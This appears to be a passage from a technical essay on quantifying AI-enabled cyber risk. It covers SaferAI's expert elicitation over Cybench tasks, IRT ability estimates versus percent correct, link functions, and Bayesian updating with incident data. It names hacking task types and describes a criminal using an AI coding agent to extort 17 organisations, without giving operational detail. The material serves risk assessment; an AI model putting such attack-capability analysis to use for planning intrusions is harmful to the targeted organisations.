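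Time horizons have a natural zero and a natural unit, but equal steps in hours are hard to accept as equal gains in ability. The essay quotes horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. In minutes, the step between them is larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale it is 1.3 doublings, which seems more reasonable. The essay suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty for them. If so, that relationship partly explains the exponential growth of time horizons, and the logarithm of the horizon is closer to an even scale of ability. The share of METR's tasks that a model completes also supports using the logarithm, since it rises by about six percentage points for each doubling of the horizon.

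The objection is strong against claims such as "progress has doubled in speed", but weaker against a lead measured in months. An estimate that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead depends on the shape of the scale because it extends a trend beyond the models that defined the trend. Once ordinary models catch up, analysts can measure the lead using only release dates and the models' ranking.

When estimating harm, the size of a step matters mainly when the analyst extrapolates, as with percent correct and ability in the malware example. If experts put the criminal group's chance of success at 0.10 with a one-hour horizon and 0.15 with a four-hour horizon, a straight line in hours gives 0.35 for a 16-hour horizon, while a straight line in doublings of the horizon gives 0.20. To choose between these estimates, the analyst needs evidence about the harm itself at or near 16 hours.

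## Linking an ability estimate to a harm parameter

A risk model needs a link function to turn an ability estimate into a harm parameter. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published two studies in 2025 that build link functions from expert judgement. Both studies condition on the hardest benchmark task that a language model can solve, but most of the procedure also works with ability.

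### A pilot with five hacking tasks

In the pilot described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts about one step of an imagined attack on a large American company. A criminal group has got into the company's systems through targeted phishing emails and must now build and install malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success at 25% without a language model.

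The researchers picked five Cybench tasks and ordered them by how long the fastest human team had needed, from 7 to 330 minutes. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest the group's language model could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per task to read a description, write down an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups and revise it. Seven experts answered every question, but Murray and colleagues excluded two for misreading the question. The table averages the final estimates of the five experts whose published answers are complete.

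| Task | Fastest human time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find hidden data in a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Exploit a memory error in a network tool | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Get round a filter on Python commands | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Escape a restricted Python environment | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
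| Get past a web application firewall | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The researchers concluded from a curve fitted to the estimates that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%. A model that saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The average estimate for the hardest task was 58%, but both members of group B said 38% and everyone in group A said at least 70%. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve the harder tasks would help them a great deal. Group B replied that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. More tests of language models would not settle this, because the two groups disagree about what the same test result means.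 An analyst should keep a separate curve for each group instead of averaging them. With 20 attempts a year and a loss of $5 million per success, as in the earlier malware example, group A's estimate for the hardest task implies an expected annual loss of $72 million and group B's implies $38 million.

The average also falls slightly from the second task to the third, although the third took people three times as long. One expert who lowered their estimate considered the third task more tedious than creative and noted that plenty has been published on how to do it. Tasks that take people longer are therefore not always more relevant to an attacker.

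In June 2026, Epoch AI judged that Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench, the pilot's scale. The pilot's curve would therefore give Mythos Preview and every stronger model the same value.

### Nine risk models built on the hardest task solved

SaferAI's larger study, published in December 2025, covers nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. In each of its risk models, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is

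product over all steps of P(step succeeds | previous step succeeded, benchmark result)

Each risk model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The root is the hardest task that a language model can solve in a single attempt, either on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Each harm parameter that AI may change depends on one of these two results.

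Nine experts provided estimates for only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. That attack has ten harm parameters, and the experts considered five tasks for each, so every expert gave 50 sets of estimates. For the other attacks, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware attack, where they had both kinds of estimates, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as Claude's.

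The models of the time increased the expected loss in seven of the nine attacks. Most of these results are based on Claude's estimates, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Their experts assumed that a language model able to solve one task could also solve every easier one. Real models don't behave this way, so the researchers needed a rule for converting a model's actual results into a single position in the difficulty ranking. BountyBench has no human solve times, so they used language models to help rank its 47 detection tasks from 1 (easiest) to 47. The best system they knew of, OpenAI's Codex running o3, had solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, whose ranks add up to 113. The researchers then added ranks from 1 upwards and stopped before the total passed 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 and adding 15 would make 120, they rated the system at task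 14.

The system had solved only two of the 14 tasks that this rating implies it can do, and task 14 was not one of them. The rule also depends mainly on the hardest successes. Without task 41 the rating would fall to 11, but without task 3 it would stay at 14.

The analyst then has to round again, because the human experts considered only five of the 47 tasks. The analyst must use the hardest of those five that is no harder than the rating. Murray and colleagues chose a task from a program called LibreChat, which they rank 13th in their worked example but 16th in their list of selected tasks. If 16 is correct, the task is too hard for a rating of 14, and they should have moved down to task 3.

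On Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 99% of the tasks that took people less than 21 minutes, 50% of those that took 21 to 90 minutes and 14% of the longer ones. The researchers converted these results in three ways. Two gave a 45-minute task, and the third gave the hardest selected task under 21 minutes. For the human estimates, all three gave the same 11-minute task, but they could hardly have given different ones because the experts had considered no task between 11 and 45 minutes. The researchers nevertheless took this result as a sign that the methods agree.

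### The hardest-task score as a limiting case of IRT

Under the 2PL with a discrimination a of 1.5, a language model has a 68% chance on an item half a unit below its ability and a 32% chance on one half a unit above. With a = 10, the chances are 99.3% and 0.7%. As a grows without limit,

P → 1 for every item with b < θ, and P → 0 for every item with b > θ

Each model then solves every item easier than its ability and fails every harder one. Psychologists call this pattern a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman, who described it in the 1940s. The hardest item a model solved determines which other items it solved, and percent correct gives the same information. The results show only that the model's ability lies between the difficulty of the hardest item it solved and that of the easiest item it failed.

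Real items don't discriminate nearly this well. Suppose ten tasks each have discrimination a = 1.5, with difficulties spaced evenly from −2.25 to 2.25. A model with θ = 0 will produce a perfect Guttman pattern only about 35% of the time, even though the 2PL describes its answers exactly. With 40 tasks over the same range, a perfect pattern would be much rarer.

In the limiting case, a Guttman scale, the results from Codex have probability zero at every ability, because no ability allows a system to fail task 4 and solve task 41. An analyst who assumes this scale therefore needs a separate rule, such as adding up the ranks, for almost every real model. With ordinary discriminations, the same results have a positive probability at every ability, so the analyst can estimate ability from all the successes and failures, calculate a standard error and run a person-fit test. These calculations require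 calibrated difficulties and discriminations, which a ranking by language models does not provide.

Scoring a model by the hardest task it solves, even once, also rewards luck. In the ten-task example, the model has a 65% chance of solving at least one task above its ability and a 22% chance of solving one at least 1.25 units above. More tasks or attempts would raise its score without any change in its ability. Requiring reliable success avoids this, but the result then depends on the success rate required. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is reliable on tasks of under 21 minutes if the required rate is 99%, and on tasks of roughly 45 minutes if it is 50%.

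An important advantage of the hardest-task score is that an expert can read the task and picture a model that solves it. An ability of 1.2 means nothing to a ransomware specialist, so an analyst who wants to use ability has to translate it into terms the specialist understands.

### Describing ability levels to experts

Educational testing has a similar problem in setting pass marks, and has used the bookmark method to solve it since the 1990s. Teachers on a panel receive a booklet of questions ordered from easiest to hardest. Each teacher marks the point where the chance of a correct answer from a student who only just deserves to pass falls below a set level, usually two in three. IRT converts that point into an ability, which becomes the pass mark.

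A risk analyst can use the method in reverse, starting from an ability and showing the experts which tasks a model at that level usually solves. Under the 2PL, the ability at which a model has a chance r of solving an item is

b + log(r / (1 − r)) / a

For a two-in-three chance, this is b + 0.69/a. The next table applies this formula to four invented tasks and gives the chance of success at three ability levels.

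| Task | a | b | Ability for a two-in-three chance | θ = −1 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a hidden instruction | 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.54 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Exploit a known memory error | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 14% | 77% | 99% |
| Escape a restricted environment | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.16 | 35% | 65% | 86% |
| Take over a protected server | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.96 | 2% | 32% | 90% |

The third task has a lower difficulty than the second, but a model needs more ability to solve it two times in three, because the third task's curve rises slowly. A booklet ordered by b alone would put the two in the wrong order for this purpose. The experts should see the chances of success as well as the order. For example, a model at θ = 1 nearly always solves the first task, solves the second about three times in four and takes over the protected server about one time in three.

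Stating the chances also settles two questions that the pilot's experts raised: whether the model could solve a task once or consistently, and whether it had one attempt or several. The experts also asked how well the company was defended, how skilled the criminals were at using language models and how long they had. The model's ability doesn't determine any of these, so the analyst has to specify them in the scenario.

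Each level needs several example tasks. Experts in the pilot doubted that one task could represent all tasks with the same solve time, and any single task may depend on one obscure fact. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task, because the tasks always came in order of increasing difficulty. Varying the order of the levels between experts would let the analyst check for this effect.

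Five levels are enough for a simple curve, and they require no more estimates than SaferAI's five tasks did. At least one level should lie above the strongest current model. The benchmark therefore needs tasks that people have solved but models usually fail, because the experts would otherwise have no basis for judging a stronger model.

At each level, the experts in SaferAI's larger study gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution to these numbers instead of using the best guess alone, because an expected loss depends on the average of a quantity and people tend to report its most likely value. If an expert's belief follows a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 5, for example, the most likely value is 0.20 but the average is 0.29.

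### Fitting the curve and applying it

A logistic curve with a floor and a ceiling is a reasonable link function for a probability:

p(θ) = L + (U − L) / (1 + exp(−s(θ − m)))

L is the chance of success without useful help from a model, and U is the highest chance that any model could give. The curve is halfway between L and U at ability m, and s sets its steepness. The analyst chooses the values that bring the curve closest to the experts' estimates, giving more weight to estimates with narrow ranges and requiring s to be positive. An occasional dip in the estimates, such as the one from 36% to 35% in the pilot, then has little effect on the curve.

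Suppose the fit gives

p(θ) = 0.25 + 0.40 / (1 + exp(−1.5(θ − 1)))

This curve is invented, although its floor and ceiling match the pilot's baseline and the upper end of its range at saturation.

| Ability | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, p | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Models X and Y both scored 60% on the earlier five-item test, but their ability estimates were 0.11 and 0.88. The curve gives p = 0.33 for X and p = 0.43 for Y, or expected annual losses of $33 million and $43 million in the malware example. Y's ability estimate had a standard error of 0.59, so p ranges from 0.35 to 0.52 within one standard error of that estimate.

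The best single value of p is its average over all plausible abilities:

expected p = ∫ p(θ) f(θ) dθ

Here f(θ) is the posterior distribution of the model's ability. A close approximation puts a weight of two-thirds on the ability estimate and one-sixth on each of the points 1.73 standard errors above and below it. For X, with a standard error of 0.63, those points are −0.98 and 1.20, where p is 0.27 and 0.48. The weighted average is 0.35, slightly higher than the 0.33 at X's estimate, because the curve steepens over this range and p rises more above the estimate than it falls below it. For Y, near the middle of the curve, the average stays at 0.43.

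The curve is also uncertain. In the pilot, the two groups differed by 25 percentage points on the fourth task, more than the width of Y's range. A longer test would narrow Y's range but not the disagreement between the experts. The analyst can include both uncertainties by simulation, repeatedly drawing one expert's curve and one ability and calculating the loss each time. In each draw, Murray and colleagues take all the harm parameters from the same expert, which preserves any tendency that expert has to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout.

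Each draw should also use the same ability for every step. Suppose the criminals use Y for an attack with five steps, each with the invented curve. Drawing a separate ability for each step gives a 1.6% overall chance of success. Using one ability for all five gives 2.0%, because a model that turns out to be stronger than estimated helps at every step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, criticises most current risk models for assuming that their parameters are independent. It points out that a model useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. A shared ability captures some of this dependence without additional estimates.

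For a number of attackers or an amount of damage, the curve works better on a logarithmic scale. Suppose 20 groups make an attempt each year, and the strongest possible model would double that number. The number of groups is then 20 × 2^F, where F is the logistic part of the curve and runs from 0 to 1. For Y, F = 0.46, which gives about 27 groups. With p = 0.43, this raises the expected loss from $43 million to $59 million. If nobody attempts the attack today, multiplying the baseline still gives zero, so the experts have to estimate the number directly.

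These figures assume that the criminals can use everything the model is able to do. The pilot split the malware step into the chance of getting such access and the chance of success with it, and asked the experts only about success. Simply multiplying the two would leave out groups that fail to get access but succeed anyway. If A is the chance of access, the full calculation is

p = A × p(θ) + (1 − A) × L

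With A = 0.5, Y's value falls from 0.43 to 0.34.

### Updating the curve with incidents

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, favour Bayesian networks partly because analysts can update them as evidence arrives. For a link function, the experts' estimates supply the prior. The update is

posterior probability of a curve ∝ prior probability × probability of the observed incidents under that curve

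If criminals make n independent attempts using a model with ability θ, and k succeed, the probability of those results is proportional to

p(θ)^k × (1 − p(θ))^(n − k)

When the model's ability is uncertain, the analyst averages this expression over f(θ). With data on several models, the analyst multiplies the results together.

Suppose the experts agree on the invented curve except for its ceiling, U. They assign a probability of 0.50 to U = 0.65 and 0.25 each to U = 0.45 and U = 0.85. Investigators then learn that two of eight attempts using a model at θ = 2 succeeded.

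| Ceiling U | Prior probability | p at θ = 2 | Chance of 2 successes in 8 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.195 | 0.636 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.053 | 0.349 |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The estimate of p at θ = 2 falls from 0.58 to 0.48. Because the ceiling affects the whole curve, the estimate for a model at θ = 3 also falls, from 0.63 to 0.51, although nobody has observed an attempt with such a model. Updating the whole curve makes good use of sparse data only if the curve's assumed shape is right. An analyst who doubts the shape can update one ability level at a time. If the experts' estimate of 0.43 for Y has the same weight as ten observed attempts, one success in five new attempts changes it to (4.3 + 1) / (10 + 5), or 0.35, without changing the rest of the curve.

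Attempts by the same criminal group provide less information than the same number of independent attempts. The same is true of answers from related models in a calibration. If one group made all eight attempts in the table, the results might reveal more about that group's skill than about the language model.

### Why field data rarely identify the curve

The update requires the number of failed attempts, which public reports seldom give. Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on thresholds, describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand payment. The agent had scanned thousands of entry points to company networks. The chance of success was below 1% if every scan counts as an attempt, but it may have been close to 100% if only serious attacks on organisations count. The analyst has to define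 an attempt the same way the experts did when they estimated p.

Reporting is also selective. Attackers reveal little about their failures, and victims may hide a successful attack to protect their reputation or never notice a failed one. If investigators learn of a share r₁ of successes and a share r₀ of failures, the success rate in their records will be

r₁p / (r₁p + r₀(1 − p))

With p = 0.25, r₁ = 0.8 and r₀ = 0.1, the recorded success rate is 73%. The analyst can use this expression in place of p in the update, but must then estimate r₁ and r₀, which are usually as uncertain as p.

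Counts of successful attacks don't identify p either, because they equal the number of attempts multiplied by p. A rise from 20 successes a year to 40 could mean that p doubled or that criminals tried twice as often. A better language model might cause either change, but they are changes in different harm parameters.

Ability is hard to separate from effort in vulnerability counts from 2026. Epoch AI counted software flaws graded High or Critical at 21 organisations. The counts were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April, when Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. If an analyst fitted a curve of flaws found against ability to these points, its slope could reflect effort as well as ability.

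Spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic's programme for those companies, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The May count was 3.6 times the baseline. If the companies put twice as much effort into searching as before, they found 1.8 times as many flaws per unit of effort. If they put in five times as much, they found 28% fewer per unit. Dividing by effort is still too simple, because people tend to find the easy flaws first and then find fewer with each extra dollar.

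Other evidence about Mythos Preview's ability is mixed. AISLE, a startup, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. In curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better at finding problems than the AI tools the project had already used. However, Palo Alto Networks, one of the companies that received free credits, reported that the latest models had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain.

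Even if spending had stayed constant, the counts would give only two levels of ability, one before Mythos Preview and one after. Two points can't determine a curve with a floor, ceiling, midpoint and slope. The counts also measure how many flaws defenders found, whereas the harm parameter is an attacker's chance of success. Finding and fixing a flaw makes a company harder to attack.

Experiments can separate ability from effort. An evaluator could give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget, or have some participants attempt an attack step with a language model and others without one. Murray and colleagues note that such experiments are expensive, that nobody can realistically run one with a leading state's hackers, and that the experiments can test only models that already exist. But experiments may become the only source of a baseline for attacks without AI. In *Open Problems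 in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues expect that as criminals adopt AI, attacks made without it will become hard to identify. They also note that public databases of vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI helped to find them.

Until better data exist, an analyst can test which part of the curve affects the estimate most. On the invented curve, raising the steepness s from 1 to 3 lowers the estimate for Y only from 0.44 to 0.41 and raises the estimate for a model at θ = 3 only from 0.60 to 0.65. Raising the ceiling from 0.45 to 0.85 increases the estimate at θ = 3 from 0.44 to 0.82, or from $44 million to $82 million a year. For the strongest models, experts' time is therefore better spent working out what would still stop a criminal group with excellent technical help than on the exact shape of the curve.

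## Choosing between ability and percent correct as the input to a harm estimate

Ability and percent correct are equally easy to use as the input to a link function. Percent correct requires no calibration, and anyone who has the answers can check it. Estimating ability is worth the extra work only if it makes the harm parameter more accurate.

### When percent correct loses nothing

If every language model has attempted every item and the Rasch model holds, language models with the same total score have the same estimated ability, and a higher total always gives a higher estimate. Any link function from estimated ability to harm can therefore be rewritten exactly as a function of percent correct.

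The test of identical items from the malware example shows how this works. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 for every item, a model with ability θ has an expected score s = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5(θ − 0.5))). Solving this for θ and substituting the result into the invented curve p(θ) = 0.25 + 0.40 / (1 + exp(−1.5(θ − 1))) gives

p(s) = 0.25 + 0.40s / (s + 2.12(1 − s))

A model that scores 68% has θ = 1, and both formulas give it a 0.45 chance of success. They also agree at every other score.

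As in the original malware example, ability and percent correct give different harm estimates only when the analyst restricts the shape of the curve. The analyst has to restrict it to some extent, because five expert estimates can't determine a curve in much detail.

Percent correct is also stable. A model that answered 340 of 500 questions correctly in March still has a score of 68% in October, but its ability estimate may change when someone recalibrates the items with newer models. Freezing the item parameters prevents this, but then the newer models' responses can't be used to refine those parameters.

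Even when items discriminate unequally, the total remains informative. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, draw attention to a neglected proof that Grayson published in 1988. It assumes a single ability, local independence and monotonicity, which the 2PL and 3PL also assume. For any ability t and any two totals v and w, with v below w, it follows that

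P(θ > t | total = v) ≤ P(θ > t | total = w)

For example, the share of models with an ability above 1 is at least as large among those that solved 300 items as among those that solved 290. The same holds for every other ability threshold.

This result concerns groups of models with the same total, so it doesn't guarantee the right order for any particular pair. On the five-item test used earlier, a model that solved only the two hardest items would have an estimated ability of 0.53, higher than the 0.11 estimated for Model X, which solved the three easiest.

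The total score is even more robust on long tests. Sijtsma and colleagues cite a 1990 theorem by Stout, which shows that the ranking by total score approaches the ranking by ability as a test gets longer. The average of all the items' curves must keep rising, but individual curves may fall in places, so a few wrong answer keys won't necessarily spoil the ranking.

### The dispute over sum scores

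Psychologists usually call the total a sum score, and they disagree about whether to use it. *Thinking twice about sum scores* (McNeish and Wolf, 2020) argues that adding up points is already a statistical model, and a restrictive one, because it corresponds to a factor model in which every item is equally closely related to the ability and contains the same amount of error. Researchers who use sum scores should therefore have to justify those assumptions, as they would for any other model.

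McNeish and Wolf's main illustration uses six items from a 1939 dataset with 301 people. Scores from the restricted factor model matched the sums perfectly. When they let each item have its own weight, the sums accounted for only 76% of the variance in the weighted scores. The estimated reliability, the share of a score's variance that does not come from error, was 0.72 for the sums and 0.87 for the weighted scores.

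This example is weaker than it looks because three of the items test reading and vocabulary, while the other three test speed. The items' loadings on the single factor ranged from 0.17 to 0.85, so the weighted score probably measures mostly one of these skills. The sum might better predict performance on a task that requires both.

McNeish and Wolf accept sum scores for rough purposes, such as a clinician's first interview with a patient, but not for precise research. They show that two scores can lead to different conclusions in later analyses even when they correlate at nearly 1. They also object that researchers often validate a test with a weighted model and then report plain sums, so they have not validated the score they report. The same problem arises in AI evaluation when a developer publishes a good 2PL fit and then enters percent correct into a risk model.

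One of Widaman and Revelle's main arguments for sum scores is that they make results easier to compare across studies. In *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time*, they complained that McNeish's reply to their earlier defense of sum scores had avoided this argument and misrepresented their claims. The advantage is real for language models. A score of 68% on the same 500 questions means the same thing in two papers, whereas abilities from two separate calibrations are on scales with different zeros and units until someone links them.

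Sijtsma and colleagues argue that a weighted score can be less accurate than a plain sum, because researchers always have to estimate each item's curve. If researchers knew the curves exactly, the weighted score would be at least as accurate. In simulations based on the 2PL, Sijtsma and colleagues correlated both the sum and the ability estimate with true ability, repeating each condition 100 times. In many conditions the sum had the higher correlation in most repetitions, and the ability estimate's correlation was never much higher than the sum's. When the true curves were not logistic, the sum's correlation was often much higher.

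Their defence covers only tests on which everyone gets the same items. They explicitly exclude adaptive testing and the linking of different tests, which are two of the main reasons for using IRT with language models. A high correlation with true ability also doesn't guarantee that the distances between scores are accurate at the top of the scale, where accuracy may matter most for a harm estimate.

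The two sides are now closer than their papers' titles suggest. McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, has no major disagreement with the content of the defence of sum scores, but questions whether they will improve research in practice. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* (2024), recommend using IRT to prepare for responsible use of scores, and add that different methods often give similar results. A risk analyst can follow this advice by fitting an IRT model to find faulty items and extra dimensions, even if the link function then takes percent correct as its input.

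A sum score can also be useful without measuring a single ability. Sijtsma and colleagues compare it to a stock market index, which summarises many companies without assuming that one hidden quantity drives their prices. They argue that sum scores ultimately get their value from predicting events that matter in practice. For a harm estimate, this seems the right standard for both ability and percent correct.

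### When estimated weights help

A short calculation shows when it pays to weight the items. Let a be an item's true discrimination and w its weight in the score, and suppose that the model has about the same chance of success on every item. The score then keeps this share of the information in the answers:

(sum of w × a)² / (sum of w² × sum of a²)

A weighted score keeps all of the information about ability when its weights are proportional to the true discriminations. If the discriminations follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, equal weights keep 78% of the information, so 100 equally weighted items provide as much as 78 ideally weighted ones. Estimated weights also keep 78% if their random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale. Estimated weights therefore improve on equal weights only if the errors in the discriminations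 are smaller than the real differences between them.

The next table uses the approximate standard errors given earlier for an average item with a = 1, treating them as errors on the logarithmic scale.

| Independent models in the calibration | Error in discrimination | Information kept by estimated weights | Information kept by equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.76 | 56% | 78% |
| 50 | 0.37 | 87% | 78% |
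| 170 | 0.20 | 96% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 99% | 78% |

The two methods perform equally well with about 28 independent models. If the real discriminations varied half as much, equal weights would keep 94% of the information, and the methods would perform equally well with about 110 models. A prior on discrimination reduces the loss from calibrating on few models. The simulations by Jiang and colleagues suggest that related models and skewed abilities increase that loss.

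There is thus little reason to expect freely estimated weights to improve on percent correct for a hacking benchmark that 20 systems have attempted. Weighting should help somewhat for a public leaderboard with thousands of models, but in this example it could add at most the missing 22%, and running more items would achieve the same.

### Scores near the ceiling

On items of equal difficulty with a = 1, the ability of a model that scores s exceeds that difficulty by log(s / (1 − s)). Going from 50% to 55% correct is a gain of 0.20 units in ability, while going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75. The table also gives standard errors for a test of 100 such items.

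| Score | Ability above the items' difficulty | Standard error of the score | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 5.0 points | 0.20 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 5.0 points | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.0 points | 0.33 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.2 points | 0.46 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.0 point | 1.01 |

Near the top of the scale, a five-point gain is a large change. A model whose score rises from 90% to 95% fails half as often. If an attack consists of ten independent steps, and the model succeeds at each as often as it does on the test, its chance of completing the attack rises from 35% to 60%. A link function that treats all five-point gains alike would not capture this.

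Converting the scores to abilities adds no evidence, however. The gap between 90% and 95% is about 1.3 standard errors on either scale. How much the conversion stretches that gap also depends on the assumed curve and, as with the Cyber ECI, on the maximum attainable score. With a normal curve instead of a logistic one, the step from 90% to 95% is 2.9 times the step from 50% to 55%, rather than 3.7 times.

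The scales differ in how they present uncertainty. A model that scores 99% has the smallest standard error in the table in percentage points but the largest in units of ability. An analyst who sees an error of one percentage point may conclude that the measurement is precise, although the test has hardly any items that could show how strong the model is. This uncertainty carries over to the harm parameter if the link function is flexible and steep near 100%, but not if it is a straight line.

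An experiment in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* shows that replacing percent correct with ability does little to reduce saturation unless the items also change. The researchers scored checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved at successive points in training. They measured how closely the scores followed the order of the checkpoints, with 1 meaning that every later checkpoint scored higher. With 100 random items from HellaSwag, the result was 0.88 for both percent correct and ability. Choosing the 100 items adaptively raised the result for ability to 0.98. On average over six benchmarks, switching from percent correct to ability on random items raised the result from 0.64 to 0.71, and adaptive selection raised it further to 0.85.

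### Missing items and changed tests

The case for ability is strongest when models have attempted different items. Suppose one model has θ = 2 and attempts only items with b = 1, while another has θ = −0.5 and attempts only items with b = −1.5. If every item has a = 1, both have an expected score of 73%, even though their abilities differ by 2.5 units.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* measures how much such gaps distort a ranking. The paper simulates four fields, 20 times each, and ranks the simulated systems both by average success rate and by ability from a 2PL fit. The last two columns give each ranking's rank correlation with the true order, where 1 means a perfect match.

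| Simulated field | Share of the table filled | Average success rate | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In the security simulation, one weak product faced only the three easiest kinds of attack, while the best product faced mostly difficult ones. Ranking the products by average success rate put the true third-best product first and the second-best fifth. The ranking was wrong because the products faced different attacks, and more trials would not have fixed it, since the simulation already ran 500 for each pair of product and attack it tested.

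A second set of simulations varied the share of missing results and the range of difficulties. The average's correlation with the true order fell as low as 0.24 when 70% of the results were missing, the range of difficulties was very wide, and which results were missing depended on difficulty. When results were missing at random, it never fell below 0.77. Ability's correlation with the true order stayed at 0.993 or above throughout.

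These figures probably overstate the advantage of ability on real benchmarks, since the 2PL generated the answers and every filled cell in this second set contained 100 trials. An evaluator of hacking agents may have only one to ten attempts per task. Still, the result for complete tables is as important as the others, because it suggests that an evaluator who can run every item on every model doesn't need IRT to rank them. Averaging only over shared items is another remedy for incomplete tables, but in the security simulation the weak product and the best one shared only one kind of attack.

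Replacing a benchmark's items creates the same problem between old and new models. If only one or two models were tested on both versions, asking experts for a new link function may be better than linking the scales.

### What the comparisons on real models predicted

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* also tested how well scores for the same checkpoints predicted results on a different benchmark. The researchers calibrated the items on 102 models, leaving out fine-tuned models and relatives of the six they tested. They then compared each checkpoint's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that targets the same skill, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense. They always used percent correct to rank checkpoints on the second benchmark. The table gives the average error in rank positions.

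| Items | Percent correct, random items | Ability, random items | Ability, adaptive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Comparing the first two columns of errors isolates the effect of scoring by ability. With 10 items, scoring by ability reduces the error by six places, but with 500 it reduces the error by less than one place. Percent correct on the complete benchmarks also had an error of 9.1. Differences this small are hard to interpret, because percent correct did worse with 100 items than with 50, which can only be noise.

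The gain from scoring by ability also varied by model. With 100 random items, it reduced the error for Pythia-2.8B, the smallest of the six models, from 23.1 to 8.3. For K2-65B, the largest, the error was 5.1 with percent correct and 5.2 with ability. If weak models benefit most, a risk analyst can't rely on the average gain to predict the gain for a frontier model.

Ability was also not always steadier than percent correct. The researchers measured how much each score fluctuated between successive checkpoints relative to its overall change. With 500 random items, ability fluctuated slightly more than percent correct, at 10.9 against 10.2. Selecting items adaptively reduced the figure for ability to 4.9. Earlier critics had called IRT a "false promise" for language models because short IRT-based tests increased such fluctuations, and these results support that criticism for tests with a fixed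 set of items.

Li and colleagues ranked more than 3,000 models by ability and by percent correct. The two rankings differed by more than ten places for 23% of the models on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag. Ten places is a small change among 3,000 models, about a third of a percentile point. If the models' scores were spread evenly over 80 percentage points, it would correspond to three or four of the 1,306 GSM8K questions. Ability and percent correct correlated at 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag.

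Models with the same percent correct can have different abilities. Two models each scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, but their abilities were 1.2 and 0.6 because the first did better on the harder items, which also discriminated better. This difference doesn't show whether ability or percent correct is more useful for estimating harm. Li and colleagues tested their adaptive scores against both measures on the full item bank, but did not compare how well ability and percent correct predict anything outside the benchmark.

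Human preferences provide such an outside measure. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models*, present a method called LEGO-IRT, which divides a model's ability on each benchmark into two parts:

ability on the benchmark = general ability + offset for that benchmark

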